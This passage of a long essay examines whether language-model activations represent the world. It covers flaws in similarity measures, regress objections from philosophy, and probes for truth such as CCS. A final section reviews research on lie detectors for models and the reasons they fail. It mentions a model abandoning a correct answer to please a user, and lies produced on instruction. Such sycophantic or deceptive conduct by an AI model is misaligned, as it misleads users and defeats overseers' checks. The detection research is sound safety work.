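With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated noise models would score about 0.09 if they had 100 units each and about 0.80 if they had 4,000 each. The effect is smaller for real activations because their units are correlated. RSA avoids this bias if it leaves out each item's comparison with itself.

To correct for such effects, we can shuffle the inputs for one model and recalculate the score. The large noise models would still get about 0.80, so their original score would not be evidence of real similarity. Gröger and colleagues (2026) re-analyzed the convergence results, correcting for chance alignment. Landau and Keren report that many of the alignment effects disappeared and the rest were more modest and local. For example, two models might represent the same cities as most similar to Paris but differ in how they relate Paris to Tokyo. Gröger and colleagues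 call this an "Aristotelian" view, in contrast to the Platonic one. The strong claim that models are converging on one picture of reality has lost much of its support, but some real alignment between models still needs explaining.

### When different systems score alike

Even without a size bias, two systems can have a similar geometry for different reasons. Dujmović and colleagues demonstrate this with two systems whose workings they know exactly. In one, the similarity of two items depends on the distance between them in a space of input features, while in the other it depends only on the angle between them.

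Suppose birds are near (1, 4) and bicycles near (4, 1). The groups are far apart and lie in different directions from the origin, so a system that uses distance and a system that uses direction can both separate them. An RSA comparison of the two systems gives a high score. Now suppose dogs are near (1, 1) and aeroplanes near (4, 4). These groups are just as far apart, but they lie in the same direction, so only the system that uses distance can separate them. The RSA score drops, although neither system has changed.

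Dujmović and colleagues call the misleadingly high score a mimic effect and its dependence on the choice of items a modulation effect. They found both effects in recordings from human and monkey brains, and they argue that the way common image datasets divide into categories makes such confounds likely. The colour study has the same weakness, because we can't tell from a score based on 18 colour terms whether activations follow the look of colours or the use of colour words if the two vary together over those terms.

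Another way to check a measure is to apply it where the right answer is known. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2022), in *System identification of neural systems*, did this for methods that compare artificial networks with brains. They replaced the brain with an artificial network of known design and tested whether the methods could pick out a network of the same design from five candidates.

One method used linear regression to predict each unit of the target network from a candidate's activations, much as a linear probe predicts a label. It worked for most layers of most targets. But when the target was an image classifier called VGG11, the candidate with the right design predicted the activations best for only three layers. CKA identified the right design for every layer of every target. It became less reliable when Han and colleagues gave it only 1% of the target's units, to imitate the limits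 of brain recording, and its results also depended on which images they used.

The result is somewhat encouraging for CKA, since a measure whose scores are too high overall can still rank candidates correctly. Researchers can also record every unit in a language model. But this test was easy because the candidates always included the right one. When researchers compare activations with a map of the world, the true explanation might not be among the candidates.

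Geometry can also give the wrong idea of what a network computes. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Representation biases* that networks tend to represent simple features more strongly than complex ones, even when they compute both equally well. Suppose a network's activation has two numbers. One is +3 for a plural subject and −3 for a singular one. The other is +1 if the subject and verb disagree and −1 if they agree, which is a more complex property. We compare this network with two others on four sentences, one for each combination:

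- A network that has only the number for plurality gives distances that correlate at 0.998 with those of the original network.
- A network that has only the number for disagreement gives distances that correlate at −0.44.

By this measure, the original network looks almost identical to one that does not represent disagreement, and very different from one that specialises in it. Yet a linear probe could read disagreement from the original network perfectly, and later layers could use it just as easily. The measure mostly reflects the size of each feature, which may not match its importance to the network.

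### Setting the map against the words

To find out whether a model relies on a map or on word associations, researchers need cases where the two give different answers. The experiment Williams proposes would create such cases by editing activations to fit either true geography or common word pairs. Barenholtz suggests looking for items whose described location differs from what their names and the surrounding words imply.

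For example, we could tell a model that an invented town called Velmora lies 2,000 km due south of Madrid. That would put it in northern Mali, but the only real place the prompt mentions is Madrid. We then apply a probe trained on ordinary cities to the activation for "Velmora". If the activation reflects mainly word associations, the probe should place the town in or near Spain. If the model has computed the town's position and encoded it as it does for real cities, the probe should place it in Africa. Changing "2,000" to "200" would put Velmora in Spain while leaving the rest of the prompt the same.

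Researchers would first have to check that the model can answer questions about the town, such as whether it is likely to snow there. Otherwise a failure might only show that the model is bad at this kind of calculation. The most informative outcome would be that the model answers correctly while the probe still points to Spain, which would suggest that the direction we had been calling latitude isn't what the model uses to reason about location. If the probe does point to Africa, researchers would next shift the activation north along the probe's direction and see whether the answers about snow change accordingly.

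Success would not rule out every text-based explanation, because a model could have learned from text how phrases like "due south" change which words are appropriate. But that explanation would also have to account for combinations of distance and direction that the model had never read. A set of associations that gives the right position for every new description does the same job as a map.

Tests of this kind matter because a network can predict very well without having learned the structure behind its data. Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' future positions accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, which should have been easy if the network had organised what it learned around Newtonian mechanics. But the forces it produced did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, and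 the formulas that best described them differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

The experiment suggests that the network didn't rely on Newton's law when it had to generalise from a few examples. Its activations may still have contained information about forces. Positions and masses determine the forces, so a probe trained on enough labelled examples might have succeeded. Similarly, a language model's activations might closely match a map of the world even if the model uses something else to answer unfamiliar questions about places.

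## The infinite regress objection

A model's activations could match the structure of the world perfectly without affecting anything the model does. Most defenders of resemblance therefore add that something has to use the match. The regress objection starts from this requirement. If using the match means understanding it, then whatever uses it can already represent things, and these defenders have assumed what they set out to explain.

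The argument goes like this:

1. A vehicle that resembles an object represents it only if something, an interpreter, takes it to stand for that object.
2. To take it that way, the interpreter must have representations of both the vehicle and the object.
3. On a resemblance theory, those representations are also vehicles that represent by resembling something.
4. By step 1, they too need an interpreter, and by step 2 that interpreter needs representations of its own.
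5. The same holds at every later stage, so the series never ends.
6. Each vehicle represents only if the later ones do, so no vehicle represents anything.

Step 6 relies on the principle that if each member of a series can only borrow something from the next, no member has it. Even someone who rejects this principle would have trouble fitting the series into a brain. Each interpretation requires two new representations, so stage n requires 2ⁿ of them. By stage 37 that is about 137 billion, more than the number of neurons in a human brain.

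A similar argument can be made against any theory on which representing requires an interpreter. If we replace "resembles" with "is caused by", we get a regress for causal theories. But a causal theorist can reject step 1 fairly easily, since smoke means fire whether or not anyone sees it. Resemblance theorists appeal to use to explain why a portrait represents the Duke of Wellington but the Duke doesn't represent the portrait, and why the objects in a kitchen drawer don't represent four macaques. If they reject step 1, they need another way to explain both.

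### Observers, rules and codes

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle attacked the view that acting intelligently always requires consulting a theory first. We can consult a theory intelligently or stupidly, so on this view, consulting it intelligently would require first consulting another theory, and so on. Explanations of seeing can lead to the same regress. If we see a tree because the brain forms a picture and an inner viewer looks at it, the viewer needs its own eyes and brain, with another viewer inside. Philosophers call this viewer a homunculus, Latin for "little man".

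Ludwig Wittgenstein's version of the objection does not require an observer. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he describes a picture of an old man walking up a steep path with a stick. The picture could look the same if the man were sliding downhill. We could add a rule for reading the picture, but the rule would consist of more marks that need interpreting. Wittgenstein imagines a table with a diagram of arrows that shows how to read across it, and notes that people could read the diagram in different ways too. A structural correspondence faces the same problem. It needs a function that assigns an object to each vehicle, and writing the function down only gives us something else to interpret.

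The psychologist Mark Bickhard argues that encodings can't be the original source of content. He calls the view that they can "encodingism". A code gives new form to content that someone already has. In Morse code, for example, three dots stand for "S", but only for people who already know about dots, the letter and the convention that links them. Letting the codes define one another doesn't help. Stevan Harnad compared this to trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary.

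A machine that receives Morse signals and prints letters shows that one of these worries can be resolved while another remains. It contains no little man, and its wiring determines which letter it prints after three dots, so nobody has to consult a rule. But Bickhard's question is still open, because the printed letters mean something only to whoever reads the printout.

### Interpretation without a further thought

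O'Brien, in *How Does Mind Matter?*, accepts step 1 and rejects step 2. He follows the nineteenth-century American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in treating representation as a relation among a vehicle, an object and an interpretation. When someone reads a street map, the interpretation is a thought about the streets. The interpretation of a vehicle in the brain can't always be a thought, because we would then be explaining mental representation by means of thoughts. But a thought about the streets also changes the person's dispositions to behave towards them, for example by making a left turn more likely. O'Brien proposes that a vehicle in the brain can change such dispositions directly, and that this change is its interpretation.

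O'Brien borrows an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room cools, until it closes a switch and starts the furnace. Dretske thought that the strip gets its content from what it indicates about the temperature. O'Brien replies that the match between curvature and temperature explains why the thermostat works. If the strip heated up without changing shape, temperature would still affect it, but the thermostat would be useless. The thermostat would work just as well if the strip's curvature merely happened to follow the temperature, with no causal link.

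We can test whether a reply of this kind ends the regress or only renames the interpreter by trying to describe the interpreter without words like "reads", "means" or "about". If the description still explains why the system succeeds, no further interpreter is necessary. The thermostat passes because we can explain its success by mentioning only the strip, the switch, the furnace and the warm air. Systems that nobody calibrated can pass too, so we don't need to treat the manufacturer who calibrated the thermostat as the real interpreter. For example, some bacteria in the northern hemisphere contain magnetic particles that steer them north and down into the oxygen-poor water they need.

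The weak point in this reply is the word "towards". O'Brien says only that we can "presumably" describe behavioural dispositions without mentioning further representations. In purely physical terms, the thermostat is disposed to close a switch when the strip reaches a certain curvature. Closing the switch affects the furnace, the air and gas consumption, so we need some reason to call this a disposition towards the air's temperature. If the reason is that the thermostat *aims* at a temperature, the explanation already assumes representation. A defender could say instead that the behaviour succeeds only if it fits the air's temperature, and that the correspondence then settles which temperature each curvature stands for. That seems reasonable, but it needs an account of success. The reply ends the series of interpreters without fully explaining what the last vehicle represents.

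Ruth Millikan also rejects step 2, though her account depends more on history than on present dispositions. She distinguishes the mechanism that produces a representation from the one that "consumes" it. When a honeybee returns from a patch of flowers, the angle of its dance corresponds to the direction of the nectar, and the other bees, the consumers, fly in that direction. They don't need to think about the dance or its correspondence to the nectar. Their mechanism only needs to have evolved to do a job that it normally does only when the correspondence holds. We can describe both the flight and the selection that shaped it without mentioning meaning, so the consumer is more than an interpreter under another name.

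Wittgenstein answered his own regress by arguing that there must be a way of following a rule that isn't an interpretation. We follow a signpost because of our training and an established custom, and at some point we simply go where it points. This answer also denies step 2. But people sometimes follow signposts wrongly, so what they do can't by itself determine how to follow them correctly.

In the 1970s, Daniel Dennett attacked step 5. He allowed that we might explain a clever system by describing inner interpreters, as long as each is less clever than the whole. We then divide each interpreter into simpler ones until the remaining jobs are simple enough for a switch. For instance, a language model that chooses between "is" and "are" has to find the subject and its number. That work could be divided among parts that each do only arithmetic, such as one that copies a value from the noun's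 position to the verb's and another that weighs that value against others.

Dennett's reply works very well against the idea that a neural network needs an inner reader, because we can inspect every operation in the network and find no one there. But we would also find no one in a network with random weights, so the reply doesn't establish which of a network's intermediate states, if any, represent something. Dennett was fairly unconcerned about this because he thought that understanding comes in degrees.

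Bickhard would not be satisfied, since a large team of Morse clerks has no more access to the meaning of a message than one clerk has. His own solution is to reject step 3. He argues that the most basic representations are expectations about what will happen if the system acts in a certain way, not resemblances or codes. Because such an expectation can turn out false, the system can discover a mistake without comparing its state to the world from the outside. This is perhaps the most thorough way to avoid the regress, but it gives up the resemblance theory, at least as an account of how content first arises.

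### Who reads the cognitive map

Neuroscientists often describe the hippocampus as containing a "cognitive map" that animals use to navigate. In *Are Neurocognitive Representations 'Small Cakes'?*, Guest and Martin (2025) ask who reads this map. Their title refers to Dretske's remark that a recipe for cake can't list a cake, even a small one, among its ingredients. Using a paper map already takes much of the ability that a theory of navigation should explain. An animal with a map in its head would likewise need mechanisms for connecting points on the map to places and for planning a route, and Guest and Martin say that nobody has yet found them.

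In their view, it is the experimenters who read neural activity as a map. Experimenters choose some landmarks, find activity that correlates with them, and call the pattern a map. But the temperature and moisture of a brick correlate with the weather, and hardly anyone thinks the brick represents the weather. These critics are equally unimpressed by structural matches. If some pattern in the brain matched the layout of a house, where the knives are closer to the forks than to the bedsheets, that would tell us very little about how the brain does anything.

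They also describe a more formal regress, named after the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, which arises when a theory explains something people do easily by a computation that would take impossibly long. For example, a theory might have an animal plan a trip to 20 feeding places by comparing every possible order. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible orders, and checking a billion per second would take about 77 years. If the animal manages it in seconds, it must be using some more efficient process that the theory leaves out.

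Dennett suggested that if a program works, we can be sure that no homunculi remain in the theory behind it. Guest and Martin reject this, because a recipe whose only step is "buy a cake" also produces a cake. Human judgement can enter a program through labelled data or feedback during training, and the program then succeeds partly because of people whom the theory leaves out. Guest and Martin are right that success alone doesn't show how a system works, but it doesn't follow that an interpreter is still at work inside a trained network. Children also learn from adults' corrections, and they can later use a word without an adult present.

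Guest and Martin conclude that no amount of correlation licenses the claim that a brain represents in a certain way. This is right if "licenses" means "proves". Correlations can still count as evidence, if only by ruling things out. If hippocampal activity carried no information about a rat's location, it could hardly be the rat's map. Their criticism is mainly about read-outs, so it has less force against experiments that change a state and predict what the system will do next. They leave room for cognitive maps, but ask neuroscientists to specify the vehicle and the operations the brain performs on it, which would amount to finding the map's reader.

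### How representing begins

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, describes a "Representation Regress" about how a physical system that represents nothing first comes to have states that represent. This regress doesn't involve interpreters. The states Wu has in mind must be directed at some feature of the world or of the system, and later processing must respond to what they are about. A mismatch must also count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just by an observer's standards.

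Wu examines five philosophical traditions and argues that each, when used to explain how a system came to represent anything, starts from a system that already represents. For example, the language of thought hypothesis starts from mental symbols, and predictive processing (on its representational reading) starts from a model with expectations about the world. Suppose a theory explains how a system acquired some representational organisation R by assuming an earlier organisation R\*. We can then ask how the system acquired R\*, and the theory will assume a still earlier R\*\*. If R\* was innate, we can ask how evolution produced it.

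To the objection that every explanation has to stop somewhere, Wu replies that some stopping points are worse than others, and that explaining the first representation by appeal to a system that already represents is like explaining the first replicator by appeal to genetic replication. Wu accepts that "deferral" may be a better word than "regress", because the claim is that existing theories keep postponing the question, not that it has no answer. A satisfactory theory would have to describe the system before it begins to represent, without using concepts that presuppose representation, and explain the change in those terms.

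The charge is hardest to sustain against theories like Millikan's. Wu agrees that natural selection doesn't presuppose representation, but argues that the organism's later use of the selected states does, because it uses them "as guiding representations". But that phrase adds representation to the description. The magnetic bacteria simply swim whichever way their particles point, which doesn't presuppose representation. Wu could plausibly reply that these bacteria lack the demanding kind of state, because nothing in them registers a failure. The question would then be how simple states developed into demanding ones, and the answer might be a series of small steps.

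Wu uses large language models to illustrate how much a system can do without clearly having made this transition. The supporting studies, from 2023 and 2024, found that models relied on word statistics when these conflicted with logic. Those models were much weaker than today's, so the results provide little evidence about current ones, but Wu's philosophical argument doesn't depend on the studies.

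### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, ends the chain with a conscious interpreter. He mainly argues that computation alone can't make an AI system conscious, because computation is a description that depends on an experiencing "mapmaker". (He works at Google DeepMind but isn't presenting the company's views, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026).) If this argument works, it would also affect claims about what a network represents.

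On the usual definition, a machine that moves from physical state p to p′ carries out a computational step from A to A′ if some mapping f gives f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′. Lerchner argues that f can't be in the machine. A transistor may settle at 5 volts on its own, but nothing about the transistor determines whether 5 volts counts as a 1 or a 0.

A standard example from electronics supports him. Suppose a circuit's output is high only when both of its inputs are high. If high counts as 1 and low as 0, the circuit computes AND. If we swap the labels, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the same circuit computes OR.

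Lerchner concludes that an agent makes the mapping by forming concepts from experience and then assigning symbols to them. He argues that this does not bring back the homunculus, because the mapmaker is the whole organism, whose metabolism divides a continuous environment into discrete states without an inner reader.

But if an organism can do this without a reader, we need to know why training can't do it for a network. He answers that a cluster found by a learning algorithm is only a statistical pattern, and that a concept such as redness needs an experience of red to anchor it. The circuit example doesn't establish this, because it shows that physics doesn't determine our labels, not that only experience could determine what a state means. The critic Alex Bogdan objects that treating concepts as if they presupposed consciousness risks deciding the issue by definition.

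The circuit responds to the same combinations of inputs whatever we call the two voltages. If the next circuit responds to 2.0 and 2.1 volts in the same way, that is a fact about the hardware, although Lerchner says the difference disappears from the computation because the mapmaker treats both as one symbol. Similarly, if we swapped the labels "singular" and "plural" on the two sides of a probe's boundary, a shift in the same direction would still make "are" more likely.

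Other responses are more sympathetic. In *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), Bishop and a co-author agree that calling something a computation depends on choices that the physical facts don't settle, such as where one state ends and another begins. They trace the idea to Alfred Korzybski and John Searle, among others, and leave open the possibility of artificial consciousness. *The Structural Conditions of the Mapmaker* (2026) accepts the argument in full and adds conditions on what can count as a mapmaker.

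### Finding a reader inside the network

If an activation stands for a plural subject because a probe decodes it that way, Bickhard's objection applies directly. The probe's output of 0.92 means "probably plural" only because a researcher labelled sentences with plural subjects as 1. The probe is like a Morse code table, and any content the activation gets from it comes from the researcher.

Later layers are a better candidate, and an intervention can test whether they use the direction the probe found. Suppose the model's preference for "are" over "is" equals the weighted sum u·h, where h is the activation and u is a list of weights in a later layer. Moving the activation a distance of 1 along the probe's direction w changes this preference by u·w/|w|. With w = (3, 4), the move adds (0.6, 0.8) to the activation. If u = (1, 2), the preference for "are" rises by 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. If u = (4,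 −3), the preference doesn't change, because 2.4 − 2.4 = 0.

The probe's accuracy is the same in both cases because we fit it without using u. In a real model, the later processing is not a single sum, but we can still shift the activation and see what changes.

If later layers respond in a way that suits plural subjects, step 2 of the regress doesn't apply to them. They multiply and add, which makes "are" more likely, and they can do this without a picture of the activation or a separate thought about plural subjects. We can therefore look for the network's own use of a state without first finding something in the network that understands it, though the layers may not satisfy every condition on representing.

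A critic could still object that an interpreter is needed at the output. A language model that only writes text depends on readers to give its words meaning, so perhaps everything inside it gets its content from them too. This objection isn't very serious for grammatical number, because subject-verb agreement is a pattern in the text itself, and the model can get it right or wrong whether or not anyone reads the sentence. It is more serious for a state that supposedly represents the climate of Mali, if the model uses that state only to produce sentences. It is less serious for a model that controls equipment or runs code, since its actions have effects that don't depend on anyone reading its output.

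### What makes content and how we know it

The questions "What makes this state represent plurality?" and "How do we know that it does?" can each lead to a regress. The six-step argument concerns the first question. It is a problem for theories on which a state gets its content from an interpreter whose own content needs the same explanation. Someone who uses a probe as evidence faces the second question. A probe needs a human interpreter, just as a thermometer does, but this is a problem only if someone claims that being decodable makes the state a representation.

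The regress about knowledge is mild for a probe on a board game, where the rules determine the labels. It is more serious when researchers use one language model to describe another's activations. To find out whether a description reflects the activation or the describer's guesswork, we could examine the describer's activations, perhaps with a third model, but then we would need to know whether to trust the third model.

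An experiment such as replacing "spider" with "ant" can end this regress, but adding more interpreters won't. We can check the model's new answer by counting an ant's legs, without interpreting another activation.

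## Fixing what a state represents and when it is wrong

Suppose a direction in a language model has passed the tests for use. A probe reads grammatical number from it on new sentences, and shifting the activation along it switches the model's output between "is" and "are". After "The key to the cabinets", the activation falls on the plural side and the model writes "are". If the direction represents that the subject is plural, the state is wrong, because the subject is "key". But perhaps it represents that either the subject is plural or a plural noun comes just before the verb. Then the state is correct, and the mistake is in how later layers use it. Or perhaps it represents which verb form a writer is likely to use next, in which case the state may also be correct, because writers do sometimes make this mistake.

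The probe's success and the intervention results are consistent with all three descriptions, but the descriptions disagree about when the state is wrong. The information a state carries and the way the model uses it therefore do not determine what the state represents. Yetman accepts this and stays neutral on whether language models represent features of the world or only features of text.

### Horses and cows at night

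Jerry Fodor raised this difficulty for theories on which a state represents whatever it carries information about. Someone who sees a cow at night may take it for a horse. We want to say that the thought is about horses and is mistaken. But if cows at night regularly cause the same thought, it carries information about "horse or cow at night". On such a theory, that is what the thought represents, so it is correct when the animal is a cow at night. Any other regular mistake would count as correct for the same reason. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the content the theory assigns contains an "or".

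*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue, applies the problem to neural networks. If a network sometimes mistakes cows for horses, the activation that represents horses will respond to both. A researcher might then conclude that the activation has several unrelated meanings, when it represents only horses and the network is sometimes wrong.

The way researchers score probes makes this harder to notice. Suppose an image classifier has a unit that turns on for all 500 horses in a test set and for 50 of the 500 cows, the ones photographed at night. A probe that reads only this unit matches the label "horse" on 950 of the 1,000 pictures, so it scores 95%. The 50 mismatches count as evidence that the unit encodes "horse" imperfectly, though they may be the network's own mistakes. If we change the label to "horse or cow at night", the score rises to 100%. If accuracy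 determined what the unit represents, we would have to prefer the second label, and the network would never be wrong.

A more accurate probe can be worse evidence of what the network represents. Suppose another direction in the same layer carries information about horns. A probe that reads both this direction and the unit can learn to output "not horse" whenever there are horns, even if the unit is active. It may then score 100% for "horse", but because it was trained to correct the network's errors, it no longer shows what the network represented the animal as.

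Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare this to forecasting share prices with the help of an uncle who is always wrong. If you reverse everything he says, your forecasts will be excellent. These forecasts depend entirely on his advice, but they aren't his opinions, and he doesn't use them when he buys shares.

Harding's correcting intervention would turn the unit off when the network is shown a cow at night and check whether the output improves. That test needs a standard for judging the output. An image classifier's training labels provide one, but it is unclear whether a language model's output should be judged by its truth or by how well it predicts the next word.

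### Truth probes and the word "not"

Truth is a good test case because it is easily confused with many similar properties. A probe that separates true statements from false ones might be detecting truth, the plausibility of the text, or what people generally say. The three are most likely to differ on statements that researchers can't check.

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained nonlinear probes on labelled statements about subjects such as animals, companies and chemical elements, and tested each probe on a subject it had not been trained on. The probes did fairly well. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta, and then added "not" to some of the test statements. The table shows the share of statements the probes classified correctly.

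| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 |
| Fourth from last | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 |
| Eighth from last | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 0.5. The probe that scored 0.373 had therefore found something that correlates with truth in ordinary statements and with falsehood in negated ones. This may be how strongly the words are associated, since "earth" and "orbit the sun" are just as strongly associated in the false statement "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes in the last column did little better than chance, even though they had trained on the unnegated facts and on 550 negated statements about companies. These results show that the probes were not detecting truth, though the model might still represent it somewhere.

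More negated examples would probably produce better probes, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that more data of this kind can't separate truth from properties that usually accompany it. Researchers can train only on statements they can label with confidence, which rules out examples like "France is hexagonal". Most of the remaining true statements are also widely accepted and found in textbooks, so a probe for "true and easy to verify online" or "believed by most Westerners" would score well too. If some labels are mistaken, a probe for common belief might even outscore a probe for truth. The original data included the statement that humans have five senses, for example, which is widely believed but not clearly true.

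### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from yes-or-no questions and writes each one out twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". Exactly one of the two versions is true. The probe assigns them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the average of

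[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two outputs of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, and a confident, consistent pair such as 1 and 0 gives a loss of 0. Before training, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from all the "No" versions, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word.

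CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is evidence against one rival interpretation, that the state CCS finds represents the answer the model is about to give.

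The loss does not use truth labels. It scores the pair 0 and 1 as well as 1 and 0, so a probe that reverses every truth value does perfectly. Burns and colleagues scored each probe under whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50%. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle show which side is which. A true statement joined to a false one with "and" is false, so the side where such conjunctions fall should be the false side.

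Settling which side is which wouldn't help if the probe has found a different property. The loss can reach zero on any property that one member of each pair has and the other lacks, such as containing the word *not*. Levinstein and Herrmann ran CCS with nonlinear probes on pairs consisting of a plain statement and its negation. The loss was low, but accuracy was only 50–57%. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for plain statements and 0.035 for negated ones, so it had learned to detect negation even though the researchers had subtracted the averages. The published version of the paper, *Still no lie detector for language models*, adds that linear probes couldn't separate the two groups after the subtraction but still found low-loss directions unrelated to truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that CCS assumes the next most obvious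 difference between the pairs, once the most obvious one is gone, is knowledge, but it may be something else.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that no test of logical coherence could isolate truth. One of their examples, the property "true and commonly believed", is weaker than it looks. For a little-known truth, neither the statement nor its negation has this property, so a probe that applies it in the same way to both gives each a probability of 0, and the first term of the loss is 1. Their other example, "believed by most people", is much harder to exclude, because most people who believe a statement reject its negation. So CCS can't tell truth from prevailing opinion. Coherence is still worth checking as a minimum requirement, because, as *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) points out, a probe whose verdicts are incoherent has failed to reveal what the model believes.

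### The geometry of true statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, replied to the negation results with cleaner data. They tested three LLaMA-2 models on short, uncontroversial statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and their negations. To find which activations mattered, they copied activations from a true statement's run into a false statement's run, and found an influential group around the full stop. When they plotted these activations along the two directions of greatest variation, the true and false statements formed visibly separate groups.

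The direction that separated them wasn't always the same. In the 13-billion-parameter model, plain and negated statements about cities separated in opposite directions in the early layers, at right angles somewhat later, and in the same direction later still. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the activations carry both truth and a second feature, such as how closely the words are associated. A simplified version of this explanation reproduces the whole sequence. Let truth contribute a vector t to the difference between true and false statements, and let association contribute a vector a at right angles to it. In plain statements the two go together, so the groups differ by t + a. In negated statements they pull apart, so the groups differ by t − a. The cosine of the angle between these two differences is

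(|t|² − |a|²) / (|t|² + |a|²).

The cosine is −0.8 (nearly opposite directions) if association is three times as strong as truth, 0 if they are equally strong, and 0.8 if truth is three times as strong. The same algebra explains the below-chance scores in Levinstein and Herrmann's table. A probe trained only on plain statements points along t + a, so whenever association is stronger than truth, it labels true negated statements false and false ones true. Training on both kinds of statement helps because the average of t + a and t − a is t.

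Researchers have since used this remedy widely. *Truth is universal* starts from the failure on negated statements and proposes a classifier that correctly classifies 94% of simple statements and 95% of more complex lies.

Negated statements also help rule out the possibility that a probe is detecting plausibility rather than truth. The 70-billion-parameter model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. Truth and probability correlated at −0.63 across the negated statements about cities, and at −0.89 across negated Spanish translations. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text, and these did worse than chance at separating true statements from false ones where likelihood and truth diverged. A probe that identifies truth in both plain and negated statements is therefore detecting something other than plausibility.

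Their interventions are less decisive on this point. They shifted activations along a probe's direction and measured the change in the model's true-or-false judgement, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model judged false statements to be true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction between the average activations for true and false statements about cities, including negated statements, scored 0.85. The direction from logistic regression, the usual way of fitting a probe, scored only 0.33, although the two probes classified the test statements about equally well. But a direction computed from the likely and unlikely text by the same averaging method scored 0.70. The test statements were plain Spanish translations, for which truth and probability correlate at 0.95, so pushing the model towards "likely" had much the same effect as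 pushing it towards "true".

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from what people commonly believe, because common beliefs about things like Denver's location are true.

### Lies, personas and instructions

Most of the recent work aims to detect deception. By the usual definition, a model lies if it states something it believes to be false, so a lie detector has to distinguish what the model believes from what it says, what the user wants to hear and the instructions in its prompt.

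In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. The examples suggest that any single representation behind this result is of something broader than truth. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true only in a novel, and "I told the jury the correct information" is a positive example because it describes ethical behaviour, whether or not anyone did it. A direction that covers all five kinds fits "what people would accept" at least as well as it fits truth about the actual world.

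The same probes did little better than chance on two kinds of lie, scoring about 0.55 where chance is 0.5. In the first, the model abandoned its own answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, the prompt was "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", and Ying and colleagues counted *true* statements as the lies, since the user expected false ones. Under that labelling, a probe for factual truth would score near 0, and a probe for what the user expects would score near 1. The score of about 0.55 suggests that the probes tracked neither reliably.

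Training on all the domains together produced a direction that worked on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions of many degrees of generality, and that a direction's failure to transfer doesn't show that the model lacks a general one. But steering the model along a general direction made its answers slightly worse, while steering along domain-specific directions raised its confidence in correct answers. The evidence that the model uses a direction is therefore weakest for the most general one. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found that the ability to detect deception and the ability to control it don't always go together.

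von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, went through the rival contents more systematically. They had three models answer factual questions in the role of a flat-earther, a medieval physician or one of 13 other characters who reject established facts. Many of the eight existing probes they tried couldn't pick out the falsehoods, particularly when the true and false answers both followed the same description of the character. To find out what the probes were reading instead, von Klinski and colleagues built three datasets in which truth ran against another property:

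- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains wrongly answered questions and a rule that rewards false answers, so a false answer becomes the more probable one.
- **A character's belief.** The model plays someone who privately believes, for example, that 7 × 6 = 13, but the prompt leaves open whether this person will say so.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets.

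Each of the eight probes failed on at least one dataset. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts with some answers that conflicted with instructions, passed on all three datasets. This is progress because it rules out three rival interpretations that earlier data had left open. But the probe could still be tracking common belief. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly as an ordinary assistant, so the truth, the assistant's usual view and accepted opinion always agree in their data.

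If a rival property always matches truth in the training data, more data of the same kind won't separate them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes fitted only on cases where a model gives true answers because it was instructed to. The true answer and the instructed answer are always the same in these cases, so the fit can't determine which one the probe will follow. When the model is later instructed to deceive, the probe may score below chance. The recommended check is to fit probes on both honest and deceptive examples before concluding that the truth has vanished from the activations. Perfect scores can be ambiguous too. In *Rift* (2026), a lie detector trained on history questions transferred perfectly to geography and science, but the lies in its data all followed one template, and the paper concedes that the probe may have learned the template.

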